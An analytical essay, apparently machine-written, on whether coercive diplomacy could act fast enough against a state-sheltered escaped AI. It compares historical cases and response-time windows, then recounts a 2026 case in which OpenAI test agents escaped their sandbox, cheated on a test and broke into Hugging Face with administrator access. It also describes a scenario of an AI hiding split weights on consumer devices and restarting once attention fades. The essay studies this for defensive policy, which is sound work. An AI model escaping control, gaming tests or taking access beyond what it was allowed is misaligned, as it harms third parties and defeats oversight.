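# Whether coercive diplomacy moves too slowly to stop a state-sheltered AI

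## What it would mean for coercion to be too slow

A state-sheltered AI is an AI system that has escaped its developers' control and that a government knowingly lets run, or protects, on its territory. No such case is publicly known, but escape is no longer purely hypothetical. According to OpenAI, agents it was testing attacked another firm's systems in July 2026. Suppose that an escaped AI is running in a data center and the government there refuses to switch it off. Officials may doubt that the AI is dangerous, or they may find it useful.

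Other governments would have reason to object. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state which loses control of its AI endangers every other state, and they expect states to deter destabilizing AI projects by threatening sabotage, from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. If a state were already sheltering an escaped AI, other governments would probably begin with demands, then move to sanctions and then limited force, as they have with states that sheltered terrorists. These steps take time, which the AI could also use. Coercion would be too slow if it took effect only after the host's compliance could no longer do any good.

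### Coercive diplomacy and its speeds

Coercive diplomacy means using threats, sanctions or limited force, short of full-scale war, to make a government stop or undo something. The concept owes most to the political scientist Alexander George. In *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy* (1994), George and Simons reserve the term for defensive uses of threats, meant to persuade an opponent to stop or reverse an action already under way. Deterrence is meant to discourage an action the opponent has not yet begun. If the coercing government uses force, it uses just enough to show resolve and make the threat of more force believable. A raid that destroyed the data center would fall outside George's definition because it would not depend on the host's consent. It still belongs in the comparison of speeds because governments often turn to such a raid only after threats have failed.

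The difficulty of coercion depends heavily on the demand. An opponent gives up less by stopping where he is than by undoing what he has done, and he is least willing to change his own government. "Give this AI no more chips" is a demand to stop, while "Shut it down and erase it" is a demand to undo. Foreign governments would most likely care about the second.

The economist Thomas Schelling had already coined a related term, compellence, for threats meant to make an adversary do something. *Arms and Influence* (Schelling, 1966) distinguishes it from deterrence largely by timing. A government that deters can lay a minefield and wait indefinitely, but one that compels has to start an action that will stop only when the other side acts. It also has to set a deadline, because without one the threat is only a posture. The right deadline is hard to choose: "Too little time, and compliance becomes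 impossible; too much time, and compliance becomes unnecessary." The target's physical and administrative ability to comply in time matters as much as its willingness. A state ordered to find and delete every copy of an AI by tomorrow morning might be unable to do so even if it were frightened and cooperative.

George avoided Schelling's term "compellence" because it covers aggressive blackmail as well as defensive pressure, and because it suggests relying almost entirely on threats. He wanted to leave room for persuasion, concessions and rewards. The difference matters somewhat here because bargaining over rewards also takes time.

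George's variants of coercive diplomacy differ in how much urgency they convey. The slowest, which George described in the 1971 edition of the book, is the try-and-see approach. The coercing government makes a demand, takes one step, and waits to see whether it works before deciding on the next, which creates no sense of urgency. The Clinton administration took this approach in Bosnia in early 1993. It demanded access for aid and acceptance of a peace plan, and alluded to air power. In April it won United Nations authority to enforce a no-fly zone that the Security Council had declared the previous October, while European partners objected to anything stronger.

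In a gradual turning of the screw, the coercing government announces at the outset that pressure will rise, then raises it in steps without setting a deadline for compliance. The Security Council used this approach after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, imposing increasingly severe sanctions.

An ultimatum has three parts: a specific demand, a time limit for compliance, and a threat of punishment credible and strong enough to make compliance look preferable. George calls an ultimatum tacit when the government leaves some of this implied. In late November 1990 the Security Council gave Iraq an ultimatum with a date of 15 January 1991. At first the date marked only the point after which the coalition might begin to fight, but it became a real deadline as it approached. Iraq did not withdraw, and war followed. In this case, the fastest variant of coercive diplomacy came more than three months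 into the crisis and allowed roughly seven more weeks.

The record that George and Simons assembled offers mixed support for skipping straight to an ultimatum when governments face an escaped AI. American governments used an ultimatum, open or tacit, in four of the book's seven cases. They succeeded in the Laos crisis of 1961–62 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, but the pressure on Japan in 1941 and on Iraq in 1990–91 ended in war. An opponent may think the ultimatum is a bluff or find it too humiliating to accept. The opponent may also attack first, as Japan did about four months after the American oil embargo, or accept just enough of the demand to weaken the pressure.

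Some of the slowness is also deliberate. One rule of crisis management that George drew from the Kennedy years is that leaders should build pauses into military operations to give the opponent time to weigh each step, read the signals and decide whether to give way. Kennedy deliberately slowed events during the missile crisis. That advice assumes that the object of the dispute stays roughly where it is while the two governments think. A sheltered AI might spread during the pause that lets its host reconsider.

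### How an AI differs from a fugitive

A trained AI model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, which training has adjusted until the model performs well. Anyone with the file and suitable computers can run the model. Compute means the resources needed to run it, which are specialized chips, the data centers that house them, and electricity. Weights are easy to copy and hide, but compute is physical, and Hendrycks and colleagues compare the strategic importance of AI chips to that of uranium in the nuclear age. A replica is a working copy of an AI, with its weights and supporting software, running on another machine.

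When a host state puts a sheltered person on a plane, foreign governments can see that they have the person they asked for. An AI can be in many places at once, so handing over one copy proves nothing about the others. Inspectors could film the shutdown of a whole building and still not know about a copy on a disk in another city. The host might not know about it either. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes a thought experiment in which the AI splits its weights among ordinary consumer devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news and restarts the system once governments relax. Gruetzemacher concedes that an AI reassembled this way might run very slowly, but the scenario shows why surrendering a server would not prove that the AI was gone.

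A threat works only if the target believes that compliance will end the punishment, and Schelling insisted that the promise to stop has to be as credible as the threat. If nobody can verify that the last copy of the AI is gone, the coercing governments cannot easily tell when to lift sanctions, and the host has less reason to expect that they ever will. A host acting in bad faith could also pretend to comply. In 1990–91, American officials worried that Saddam Hussein would announce a partial withdrawal from Kuwait to weaken the ultimatum. A government sheltering an AI could do something similar by giving up one copy and keeping the rest, and it would lose almost nothing.

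Unlike a fugitive, however, an advanced AI operating at scale cannot last for years on very little. Gruetzemacher lists data centers, networks, power, factories and robots as the infrastructure on which such a system would depend. Outsiders can watch, bomb or cut off many of these. Much of the dispute about speed depends on the technical question of how far an AI could manage without the large and visible ones.

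### Response time and the window

"Too slow" needs a meaning that could turn out false. Response time is the time from the triggering incident to the moment when outside pressure actually stops or contains the AI. It is the sum of four parts:

response time = detection + attribution + authorization + compliance or enforcement

Detection ends when someone outside notices that something has happened. Attribution means establishing who or what caused the incident, where it is run from and whether the host state knows. This can be slow even when the culprits are human. George and Simons observe, for example, that Libya's covert backing of terrorist groups made it hard to assign political responsibility. Authorization is the decision to act, including any agreement needed from allies and legislatures. The last stage runs until the host complies or someone enforces the demand against its will.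 If two stages overlap, as when governments draft sanctions while investigators are still tracing the source, the overlap counts only once toward the total time.

The window is the time, measured from the same incident, during which the host's compliance, or a strike on its territory, would still stop or contain the AI. Coercion is too slow when the response time is longer than the window. In an invented example, detection takes 3 days, attribution 20, authorization 10 and compliance 30, for a response time of 63 days. That is fast enough if the window is 90 days but too slow if it is 40. A harsher threat shortens only the compliance time. If the window is 30 days, even immediate compliance would come too late, because the first three steps take 33 days.

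An AI could put itself out of reach in more than one way, so it helps to distinguish three windows.

The copying window closes when copies of the AI exist that neither the host nor the governments pressing the host can reach. Gruetzemacher describes a similar "self-exfiltration window", a short phase in which a highly capable system has become independent but has no redundant infrastructure yet, and so still relies on computers that authorities can identify.

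The resource window closes when the AI can obtain money, compute and power without the host's help. It deserves separate treatment because a copy on a disk does nothing until somebody runs it, so an AI with a thousand hidden copies but no chips is contained for now.

The dependence window closes when entrenchment, the host's growing reliance on the AI, has gone so far that giving the AI up would harm the host more than defying the outside world. *Deterrence and Coercive Diplomacy* (Levy 2008) offers a psychological reason to expect coercion to be harder at this point. People weigh losses more heavily than equal gains and take greater risks to avoid them, so coercion is less likely to work on leaders who see themselves as losing something. A government asked to pull an AI out of its banks and its army is more likely to see the demand as a loss than one asked to forgo an AI it has barely used.

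These windows rule out different options when they close. Once the AI has safe copies and its own resources, the host's consent is no longer enough, because the AI would carry on elsewhere. Once the host depends on the AI, its consent would still work, but foreign governments may be unable to get it with any pressure they are willing to apply. A strike might still succeed at that point. A government that relies on persuasion therefore has to worry about all three windows, while one that is prepared to use force can worry less about the host's dependence but still has to worry about copies and resources. Each window would probably close gradually, and outsiders could keep pressing the host for weeks without knowing that one had closed.

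### The argument in four steps

With these terms in place, the argument that coercive diplomacy moves too slowly runs as follows.

1. Coercion takes weeks to years.
2. A capable AI could copy itself beyond reach, secure independent resources or make its host depend on it sooner than that.
3. Once the AI has passed these points, coercion cannot achieve its aim.
4. Therefore responses must be faster, or governments must authorize them in advance.

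The evidence for (1) is historical. States have sheltered wanted people before, and other states have tried to make them stop. The dates of the demands, resolutions and surrenders show how long this took, but we can't tell from them whether governments would move at the same pace against a danger they considered far more urgent.

Claim (2) draws on tests in which researchers give AI systems the means to copy themselves or earn money under controlled conditions, and on projections from those tests. How a more capable system would fare in the open, against people trying to stop it, is conjecture. The word "could" in the claim is also ambiguous, since it can mean anything from barely possible to likely, and it is much easier to support the view that something is possible within a month than that it is likely.

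The support for (3) is mostly reasoning about how copies and dependence would affect the host's options, with some evidence from past crises. George and Simons found that a completed seizure, like Iraq's of Kuwait, is extremely hard to reverse by pressure, while an action that has only just begun and relies on outside support is easier to stop. Much also depends on the aim. If the aim is to erase the AI, a single unreachable copy defeats it. Gruetzemacher sets a lower bar for containment, under which the AI may survive as long as it cannot operate freely. By that standard, losing the chance to prevent copying would be a setback, but containment could still succeed.

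The three claims before (4) are not enough to establish it. Coercion is too slow if it takes longer than the window for stopping the AI, and governments could also lengthen that window, for example by guarding model weights and tracking chips so that an escaped AI takes longer to get established. The "must" in (4) also assumes that a faster response would not do more damage than a late one. A preauthorized response is one that leaders approve before a crisis, to be carried out under stated conditions without a new political decision. Stock exchanges and nuclear reactors already have automatic shutdowns of roughly this kind. But an exchange that halts trading by mistake loses some hours of business, while a mistaken strike on another country's data center could start a war. Assessing (4) therefore requires evidence about past false alarms as well as the speed of machines.

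## How long states took to give up the people they sheltered

Syria expelled the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan about three weeks after a Turkish general publicly demanded it. Libya handed over two men suspected of bombing an airliner more than ten years after the attack. Both can be called successes for coercive diplomacy. The argument's first premise, that coercion takes weeks to years, is wide enough to cover both, so it is hard to dispute but not very informative. For an escaped AI, it matters more which case the host would resemble, and that depends on what delayed Libya and what made Syria act quickly.

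### Libya and the Lockerbie suspects

A bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over the Scottish town of Lockerbie on 21 December 1988, killing 270 people. Almost three years passed before anyone made a formal demand of Libya. Investigators had at first suspected Syria and Iran, according to Jentleson and Whytock's *Who “Won” Libya?* (2006), a study of American pressure on the Libyan leader Muammar Qaddafi. In November 1991 the United States and Britain indicted two Libyan intelligence agents and demanded that Libya surrender them for trial, accept responsibility for its officials' actions, disclose everything it knew, pay compensation, and show that it had given up terrorism.

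The United Nations Security Council backed these demands on 21 January 1992 in resolution 731. Western diplomats said they would seek sanctions "in a matter of weeks" if Libya refused, according to *This Day in History* in the *Macau Daily Times*. The Council approved sanctions ten weeks after resolution 731, passing resolution 748 by ten votes to none, with China, India and three other members abstaining. From 15 April 1992, states had to refuse flights to and from Libya, stop supplying it with aircraft parts and arms, and reduce the staff of Libyan diplomatic missions. In November 1993, resolution 883 froze Libyan funds abroad and banned the sale of some oil and gas equipment to Libya, but still allowed the country to sell its oil.

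Qaddafi began to bargain long before he handed over the two suspects. In March 1992, before the sanctions took effect, he proposed that they stand trial in a neutral country, but Britain and the United States did not accept. He had also made informal approaches that winter through two Americans, one of them the former senator Gary Hart. Hart later wrote that the State Department ruled out any discussion until Libya turned over the bombers. The victims' families had great influence in Congress, and any American official who compromised would have had to answer to them.

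By 1997 the coalition behind the sanctions was weakening. African and Arab states were pushing to lift them, Russia called for a compromise on the trial, and South Africa's president, Nelson Mandela, added his support. Madeleine Albright, then the American secretary of state, wrote in her memoirs that the United States began to consider other options as its chances of maintaining the sanctions fell. The UN Secretary-General's report of 5 April 1999 cites a letter of 24 August 1998 in which Britain and the United States offered a trial before a Scottish court sitting in the Netherlands. Qaddafi wanted assurances that the two governments would not use the trial to bring down his own, and Mandela and the UN helped provide them. The two suspects arrived in the Netherlands on 5 April 1999, a little over seven months after the offer.

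So Libya had proposed something like the final deal more than six years before the handover, which came seven years after the demands. Perhaps Qaddafi did not mean it in 1992. Jentleson and Whytock attribute much of his later flexibility to trouble at home. Libya's output fell by 30 percent in 1993 and inflation reached 50 percent the next year, which Jentleson and Whytock blame on falling oil prices and mismanagement as well as sanctions. Army officers also attempted at least one coup, and fighting with Islamist groups killed an estimated 600 people between 1995 and 1998. When a reporter asked UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan on the day of the handover whether seven years of sanctions were primarily responsible, he said he preferred to think that they had "played a role" (United Nations, 1999). No one offered Libya the Netherlands court in 1993, so we can't know whether it would have accepted.

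Libya gave way faster on a narrower demand. In 1996 the American defense secretary, William Perry, said the United States would not let a suspected chemical weapons plant at Tarhuna begin production and would consider using any weapon it had. By March 1997 news agencies were reporting that Libya had stopped building the plant. Libya did keep the rest of its chemical program. The Tarhuna case is closer than Lockerbie to a demand about an AI in a known data center, because the threat concerned a single building that outsiders could see and bomb.

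The handover satisfied only one of the five demands. The Council suspended its sanctions without lifting them, and a United Nations (1999) press release from that week lists what Libya still had to do, including a concrete renunciation of terrorism. Libya agreed to pay the families $2.7 billion in August 2003, nearly twelve years after the original demands. In the meantime it had tried to acquire a nuclear weapon, taking delivery of two advanced centrifuges in September 2000 and ordering 10,000 more.

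### Sudan and the men it did not hand over

In June 1995 gunmen tried to kill Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia. Ethiopia accused Sudan of involvement and of sheltering three suspects. The Organization of African Unity asked Sudan to extradite them. On 31 January 1996 the UN Security Council unanimously repeated the request in resolution 1044 and told Sudan to stop supporting terrorists. Sudan denied the allegations and promised to cooperate, according to a UN press release, *Security Council Calls on Sudan to Extradite Suspects in Attempted Assassination* (1996).

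Three months later, on 26 April, the Council adopted Resolution 1054 by thirteen votes with two abstentions. It gave Sudan until 10 May to act or face what the UN announcement, *Security Council Demands Sudan Act to Extradite Suspects in Assassination Attempt* (1996), called limited sanctions, which meant fewer Sudanese diplomats abroad and restrictions on official travel. Sudan did not comply, and on 16 August the Council threatened further sanctions if it did not extradite the three within 90 days, as the oil-industry weekly MEES reported in *Security Council Threatens Sudan With Further Sanctions* (1996). By then, nearly fourteen months after the attack, Sudan had not handed over any of them.

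Sudan had, however, stopped sheltering Osama bin Laden, the founder of al-Qaeda, whom neither resolution named. He had lived there since the early 1990s, and American officials had been pressing the government to expel him. He left for Afghanistan in May 1996. The American commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 later explained that the United States had no legal basis for asking Sudan to hand him over, because it had not yet indicted him.

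Sudan may have been more willing to expel bin Laden than to hand over the three suspects because a trial was riskier for its government. Bin Laden was a foreign guest, and sending him away might ease the country's isolation. The suspects might have implicated Sudanese officials if they talked in an Ethiopian court. This is an inference from the government's position, since the resolutions do not record its reasons, but it also fits Libya, where the suspects were the state's own intelligence officers and Qaddafi worried about what a trial could lead to.

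Bin Laden's departure did not end the danger. By the time al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania on 7 August 1998, killing more than 200 people, he was a guest of the Taliban, the movement that controlled most of Afghanistan. Diplomacy started again with the new host. The Security Council demanded in October 1999 that the Taliban turn him over (resolution 1267) and added an arms embargo in December 2000 (resolution 1333). The Taliban never surrendered him. The United States and its allies went to war in October 2001, after al-Qaeda had killed almost 3,000 people in the United States.

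### Syria and Öcalan

Abdullah Öcalan led the Kurdistan Workers' Party, or PKK, which had been fighting the Turkish state since 1984. He ran it from Damascus for years, although Syria denied that he was there. Syria had reason to keep him, because the PKK gave it something to bargain with against Turkey, which controls the headwaters of the Euphrates and was building dams on the river. His expulsion is unusually well documented because the Syrian vice president, Abdulhalim Khaddam, took official papers with him when he later broke with the regime. Al Majalla's *The story behind Abdullah Öcalan’s high-profile exit from Syria* is based on those papers. Khaddam had an interest in how the story made him look, but his dates fit the Turkish ones fairly well.

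The crisis began on 16 September 1998, when the commander of Turkey's land forces, Atilla Ateş, called on Syria to expel the PKK and its leader, Abdullah Öcalan, in a speech near the border, according to Al-Monitor (2013). Turkey's chief of staff then spoke of an "undeclared war", and newspapers reported that 10,000 more troops were heading for the border. On 1 October a warden handed Syria's president, Hafez al-Assad, a statement from Turkey's president, Süleyman Demirel, threatening military action. Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, flew to Damascus on 4 October and then carried messages between the Turkish and Syrian capitals. When the Syrian foreign ministry summoned Turkey's ambassador to protest, he told the Syrians to hand Öcalan over or kick him out, and Turkey would "take it from there".

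Khaddam and the foreign minister settled on the second option on the evening of 5 October. The next day Khaddam met Öcalan in a security chief's office and pressed him to leave. Öcalan said it might take a while to arrange, and Khaddam answered that time was not on Syria's side. Öcalan flew to Greece on 8 October, seven days after Demirel's statement reached Assad, though many accounts give the date of the flight as the 9th.

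Turkey had asked for more than this. Its written demands, attached to the agreement the two countries signed at Adana on 20 October, included Öcalan's extradition and the prosecution of PKK members (Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 1998). At Adana, Syria promised that Öcalan would never return and that it would allow the PKK no camps, weapons, money or transit. The Syrian delegation agreed only to pass Turkey's proposal for a system to monitor compliance on to Damascus.

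Assad yielded because he expected to lose. His best forces were in Lebanon and on the Golan Heights facing Israel, and he never reinforced the Turkish border, according to an analysis from the Washington Institute, an American think tank. Turkey had about 200 F-16 fighters, while Syria had about 40 modern combat aircraft in total. Khaddam explained that Syria would risk war for its central causes, but that to do so for Öcalan "made no sense".

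Syria's response looks slower when measured from Turkey's earlier demands. Turkey had sent Syria substantially the same demands on 23 January 1996, and Öcalan left 989 days later. Syria had also signed agreements in 1987, 1992 and 1993 that contained most of the Adana promises. After each one, according to the Washington Institute, Syrian support for the PKK declined for a time and then resumed. The Syrian official who signed in 1998 had also signed in 1993. *Turkish-Syrian Relations* (Makovsky and Eisenstadt, 1998) warned during the crisis that Turkey would doubt any new pledge and that war remained possible. The warning was reasonable given this record, but it proved too pessimistic. Turkish officials said in February 1999 that they were satisfied with Syria's conduct, and relations stayed good until the Syrian war began in 2011.

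### The dates side by side

The table counts days from the event that set off each confrontation. No single attack set off the one with Syria, so the count there starts with the general's speech, which makes coercion look faster.

| Host and wanted person | Clock starts | First UN demand | First UN sanctions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libya: two Lockerbie suspects | Bombing, 21 December 1988 | Day 1,126 | Day 1,211 | Handed over for trial on day 3,757 |
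| Sudan: three suspects in the attack on Mubarak | Attack, 26 June 1995 | Day 219 | Day 319 | Still not extradited on day 417; bin Laden, whom the UN had not asked for, left after about eleven months |
| Syria: Öcalan | Turkish general's speech, 16 September 1998 | None; Turkey made the demand on day 0 | None | Expelled on day 22; Adana agreement on day 34 |
| Taliban: bin Laden | Embassy bombings, 7 August 1998 | Day 434 | Day 464 | Never handed over; war on day 1,157 |

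In the Libyan case, the United States and Britain took 1,071 days to issue their five demands, more than a quarter of the total response time. Even if Libya had complied immediately, the response would have taken almost three years.

Governments brought sanctions into force about one to three months after making a demand at the UN. Most of the remaining time passed while the host refused to comply despite sanctions, or while the two sides disagreed about terms. This lasted seven years for Libya and nearly two for the Taliban. The sanctions were modest in all three UN cases, so they are weak evidence of how a host would respond to a blockade or a total trade embargo.

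### Why Syria moved in weeks and Libya in years

The most obvious difference is the threat. Assad faced a probable invasion by Turkey, a stronger neighbor, and he could not meet it without stripping his defenses against Israel. He had nothing to gain from waiting while Turkey mobilized. Qaddafi faced a flight ban and a freeze on some of his money, which he tolerated for years. Delay even helped him, because the coalition against him was losing members.

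Turkey's demand was also easier to meet than the one Libya faced. Öcalan was a foreigner whom Khaddam had already tried to persuade to leave in 1996, and Syria could expel him without admitting that he had ever been there. The Adana minutes record Syria's assurance that "As of now, Öcalan is not in Syria". Libya had to send its own officers to a foreign court that might trace their orders to their superiors. Jentleson and Whytock emphasize that Qaddafi kept asking for guarantees that the United States wanted to change his policy, not remove him. Those guarantees took months to negotiate, even after both sides had agreed on where to hold the trial.

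In pressing Libya, the Americans and British also needed votes on the Security Council, had to keep the support of European and African governments, and answered to the victims' families at home. Turkey needed no other country's vote, and it could settle for expulsion when extradition proved too humiliating for Assad. Mubarak's mediation also helped by letting Syria make concessions to a friendly Arab state as well as to Turkey.

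Two cases can't show how much each of these explanations matters, because they all predict the same result. The Tarhuna plant provides a little more evidence. Libya stopped building it within months when faced with an explicit threat of force over that one building. This happened in the middle of the seven years in which Libya, with the same leader and the same economy, was refusing to surrender the suspects. That suggests the threat and the size of the demand mattered more than anything peculiar to Libya. But the Taliban still refused to surrender bin Laden when an American attack was plainly coming, so the pattern doesn't always hold.

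If the AI were an unwelcome arrival that officials had merely failed to remove, the state sheltering it might give it up as quickly as Syria's Assad gave up Öcalan, particularly if it could do so quietly. A government that had helped the AI escape, or had put it to work in its own ministries, would be in a position closer to Libya's, because investigators who examined the AI might find out what the government had done with it.

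### What larger samples add

Four episodes are a small sample, and larger collections of cases are less encouraging about coercion in general. In a 2003 study that Jentleson and Whytock cite, Robert Art and Patrick Cronin put the success rate of American coercive diplomacy at 32 percent across their own cases and those of George and Simons. The United States was militarily stronger than its target in all of these cases.

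*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott, is the best-known collection of sanctions cases and covers episodes since the First World War. They score each episode from 1 to 4 on how far the target met the demand and on how much the sanctions contributed, then multiply the two scores. A result of 9 or more counts as a success. In the 2007 edition, 34 percent of 204 observations were successes, as were about half of those where the aim was a modest change of policy. The political scientist Robert Pape objected to the scoring. He accepted only five of the 40 successes in an earlier edition, finding among other things that military force had settled 18 of the 40. If he is right, sanctions hardly ever work alone, and a government that relied on them to get an AI switched off would be wasting time.

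Hufbauer and his colleagues also advise governments to impose sanctions at full strength from the start, because gradual pressure gives the target time to adapt. The UN increased its pressure on Libya gradually. If the advice is right, that approach partly explains why the process took seven years.

Both counts leave out targets that gave in to the threat of sanctions, which is an important omission because governments usually threaten sanctions before imposing them. The TIES project (Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions) was meant to fix this by recording threats as well. It contains 1,412 episodes between 1945 and 2005. How often coercion works in these data depends heavily on whether a negotiated settlement counts as a success, and the Lockerbie deal shows why that is debatable.

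Todd Sechser did something similar for threats of force, using data on 210 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001. Each was an explicit demand backed by a threat to attack. The target met the demands in full, without serious fighting, in about 41 percent of cases, which is a higher success rate than that of sanctions. But governments choose which threats to make, so the two rates do not show what would happen if a government switched methods.

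None of these collections is mainly about states that shelter militants, but Kenneth Schultz addressed that problem in a 2010 article on governments that back rebels in a neighbor's civil war. He argues that such disputes are hard to settle because the support is covert. The neighbor cannot easily tell whether the support has stopped, so it has little reason to trust a promise to stop, and the dispute tends to recur. Turkey's agreements with Syria in 1987, 1992 and 1993 fit this pattern.

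In *Triadic Coercion* (2018), Wendy Pearlman and Boaz Atzili examine Israel's attempts to make neighboring governments restrain militants and find that pressure works better on strong regimes than on weak ones. A strong regime can order its police and army to act and expect them to obey. Attacking a weak one may only make it less able to comply. Assad was able to get Öcalan out of Syria within three days of deciding to. A government that barely controls its own territory might not be able to do the same with an AI.

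### Is the slowness a speed limit?

One argument against treating these durations as a limit draws on Lockerbie. The attack was over, and the two suspects in Libya were not obviously preparing another, so Britain and the United States could hold out for six years for the court they wanted. A government that feared an AI would be out of reach by the end of the month would presumably accept a worse deal sooner, or threaten something more frightening than a flight ban. On this view, the seven years Libya took to give up the suspects reflect how long Britain and the United States were willing to wait.

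I think this objection is largely right about Libya, but it does not refute the premise. Turkey had good reason to hurry, since the war with the PKK had killed more than 30,000 people by 1998, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Kurdish Question in Turkish Politics* (2001). Yet it put up with Öcalan's presence in Damascus for well over a decade because it was not confident it could win a fight with Syria. The Washington Institute says this changed in the 1990s, when Turkey was rearming, Syria had lost its Soviet patron, and Israel had begun training with the Turkish military. Urgency shortens the wait only if the government that feels it can also make a threat the host believes. A nuclear-armed host could therefore keep an AI for a long time, even as its neighbors grew desperate.

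However, the table probably understates how often states gave people up quickly. If an ambassador asks for a fugitive in private and the host puts him on a plane that night, there may be no resolution, no sanctions and no article in a political science journal. Cases that drag on are more likely to become famous. We don't know how many quick successes are missing, and many of them presumably involved friendly governments giving up people they did not want. Those cases are a poor guide to how a government determined to keep its AI would respond.

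Selection bias also makes coercion look easier than it would be, because governments tend to avoid making demands that they expect a powerful state to refuse. Libya, Sudan, Syria and Taliban-ruled Afghanistan were all much weaker than the states confronting them, and none had a nuclear weapon. The states with the most chips and data centers today include some of the strongest in the world. These four cases don't show whether, or how quickly, one of those states would yield.

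The quick results also depended on expulsion, which would be dangerous with an AI. Sudan and Syria made bin Laden and Öcalan leave but did not hand them over for trial. Öcalan passed through Greece, Russia and Italy before Turkish agents caught him in Kenya in February 1999, four months after Syria expelled him. While he was in Rome, two-thirds of respondents to one Turkish newspaper's unscientific online poll thought Turkey had been better off with him in Damascus. Turkey could accept his expulsion because he was still one man and its agents could follow him. Expelling an AI might only give it a second country to run in, so foreign governments would have to insist on a shutdown, which is closer to what Turkey asked for than to the expulsion it got.

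## Where the time goes between an incident and a response

The Lockerbie investigators took almost three years to indict anyone. An AI that breaks into computers leaves logs, which are much quicker to search than the wreckage of an airliner. For example, OpenAI took 11 days to recognize its own agents in one break-in in the summer of 2026, and 54 days in another. (An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser.) In the second case, OpenAI then waited another 30 days before telling the government whose system the agents had entered.

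Neither case involved a host state, and the agents were part of OpenAI's own tests. The cases are useful because their dates are known and the people involved have explained some of the delays. Before the next incident, companies and governments can shorten delays caused by habits or decisions, but better planning will help less with delays caused by the difficulty of the problem.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

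In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack, in an environment it had meant to keep off the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes OpenAI's explanation that the agents were trying to cheat on the test.

Hugging Face later recovered a record of the agents' actions that begins at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and ends at 14:14 on 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the first leak of internal data from a Hugging Face server to 04:38 on 11 July, a Saturday. So Hugging Face stopped the intrusion about four and a half days after the agents' first recorded move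 and less than two and a half days after that leak. The agents moved faster, going from running commands on one part of the system to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company got its first warning from an automated system that uses language models to sort security alerts. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response. After the warning, the company had to make sense of more than 17,000 recorded actions, most of which had failed, according to Fortune (2026). Commercial AI models refused to help because the logs were full of attack commands. Hugging Face switched to a model it could run on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours, when it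 would usually take days. A company with such a model ready beforehand would avoid the delay caused by the refusals.

Hugging Face knew that an AI was responsible for the break-in before it knew whose AI it was. Its 16 July disclosure said that it did not know which model had powered the agents. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached its data. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, an alert about activity inside OpenAI's own network led its staff to the tests, and by 17:37 they had begun stopping them. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because of the break-in, and its investigators had also come across the name of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that this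 was how OpenAI found out that it was behind the attack.

Identifying the culprit therefore took a week after Hugging Face cut the agents off. Part of that delay was hard to avoid, because neither company knew that the other had evidence it needed. But the two were already in contact on 17 July, and if Hugging Face had found the server's name by then, a single question between them might have identified the culprit.

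The longer delay was inside OpenAI. Its report shows that agents had reached the internet in ways they were not supposed to by 26 May, and that an internal team noticed some of this around the same time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to the hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Late on 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal server, and responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took the server offline, rebuilt it and fixed the weaknesses they knew about. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

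Throughout the 55 days from 26 May to 20 July, somebody at OpenAI had already seen a sign that something was wrong. According to the report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognize the significance of the agents' communication with one another, though in hindsight some of the signals could have prompted an earlier reaction. Reacting earlier was harder than it now looks, because OpenAI was testing whether its agents could hack and responders expected to see signs of hacking.

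### Warning signs that trigger nothing

Intelligence agencies have a method for this problem, called indications and warning. Analysts list in advance the behavior that would point to a threat, then watch for evidence of it. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, applied the method to AI five months before the Hugging Face intrusion. They propose seven indicators:

- scheming, or covertly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend
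- manipulation of users or operators
- deception
- attempts to avoid shutdown or correction
- unauthorized acquisition of resources, which includes acquiring elevated permissions
- competent pursuit of the wrong goal in unfamiliar situations
- gradual drift away from the behavior the developers trained

The warning levels run from 0 to 5. At level 1, the behavior has appeared only in research settings. Level 4 means widespread incidents in deployed systems, three or more indicators in a single case, evidence of strategic concealment, and measurable harm. At level 5, controls have failed and corrective measures no longer work.

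The administrator-level break-in that OpenAI's staff discovered on 5 July fits the description of unauthorized resource acquisition. A list of indicators would have helped them classify it, but not decide whether to stop the tests. OpenAI has since promised to specify which kinds of behavior trigger an escalation and to clarify who may pause or terminate an activity. If these changes work, they will shorten a delay that no foreign government could have shortened.

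The indicators would be less useful to other governments, because most of them show up in an AI's reasoning or in the logs of the machines it runs on, which a host state could keep to itself. Outsiders would have to rely on spies or on what the AI did to computers in other countries. The levels also describe how far the problem has developed in general, and don't help anyone locate a particular system. But Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect loss of control to emerge gradually. If they are right, governments could do some of the investigating before a crisis, and detection and attribution would take up less of the window than after a sudden escape.

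### The Medicare portal

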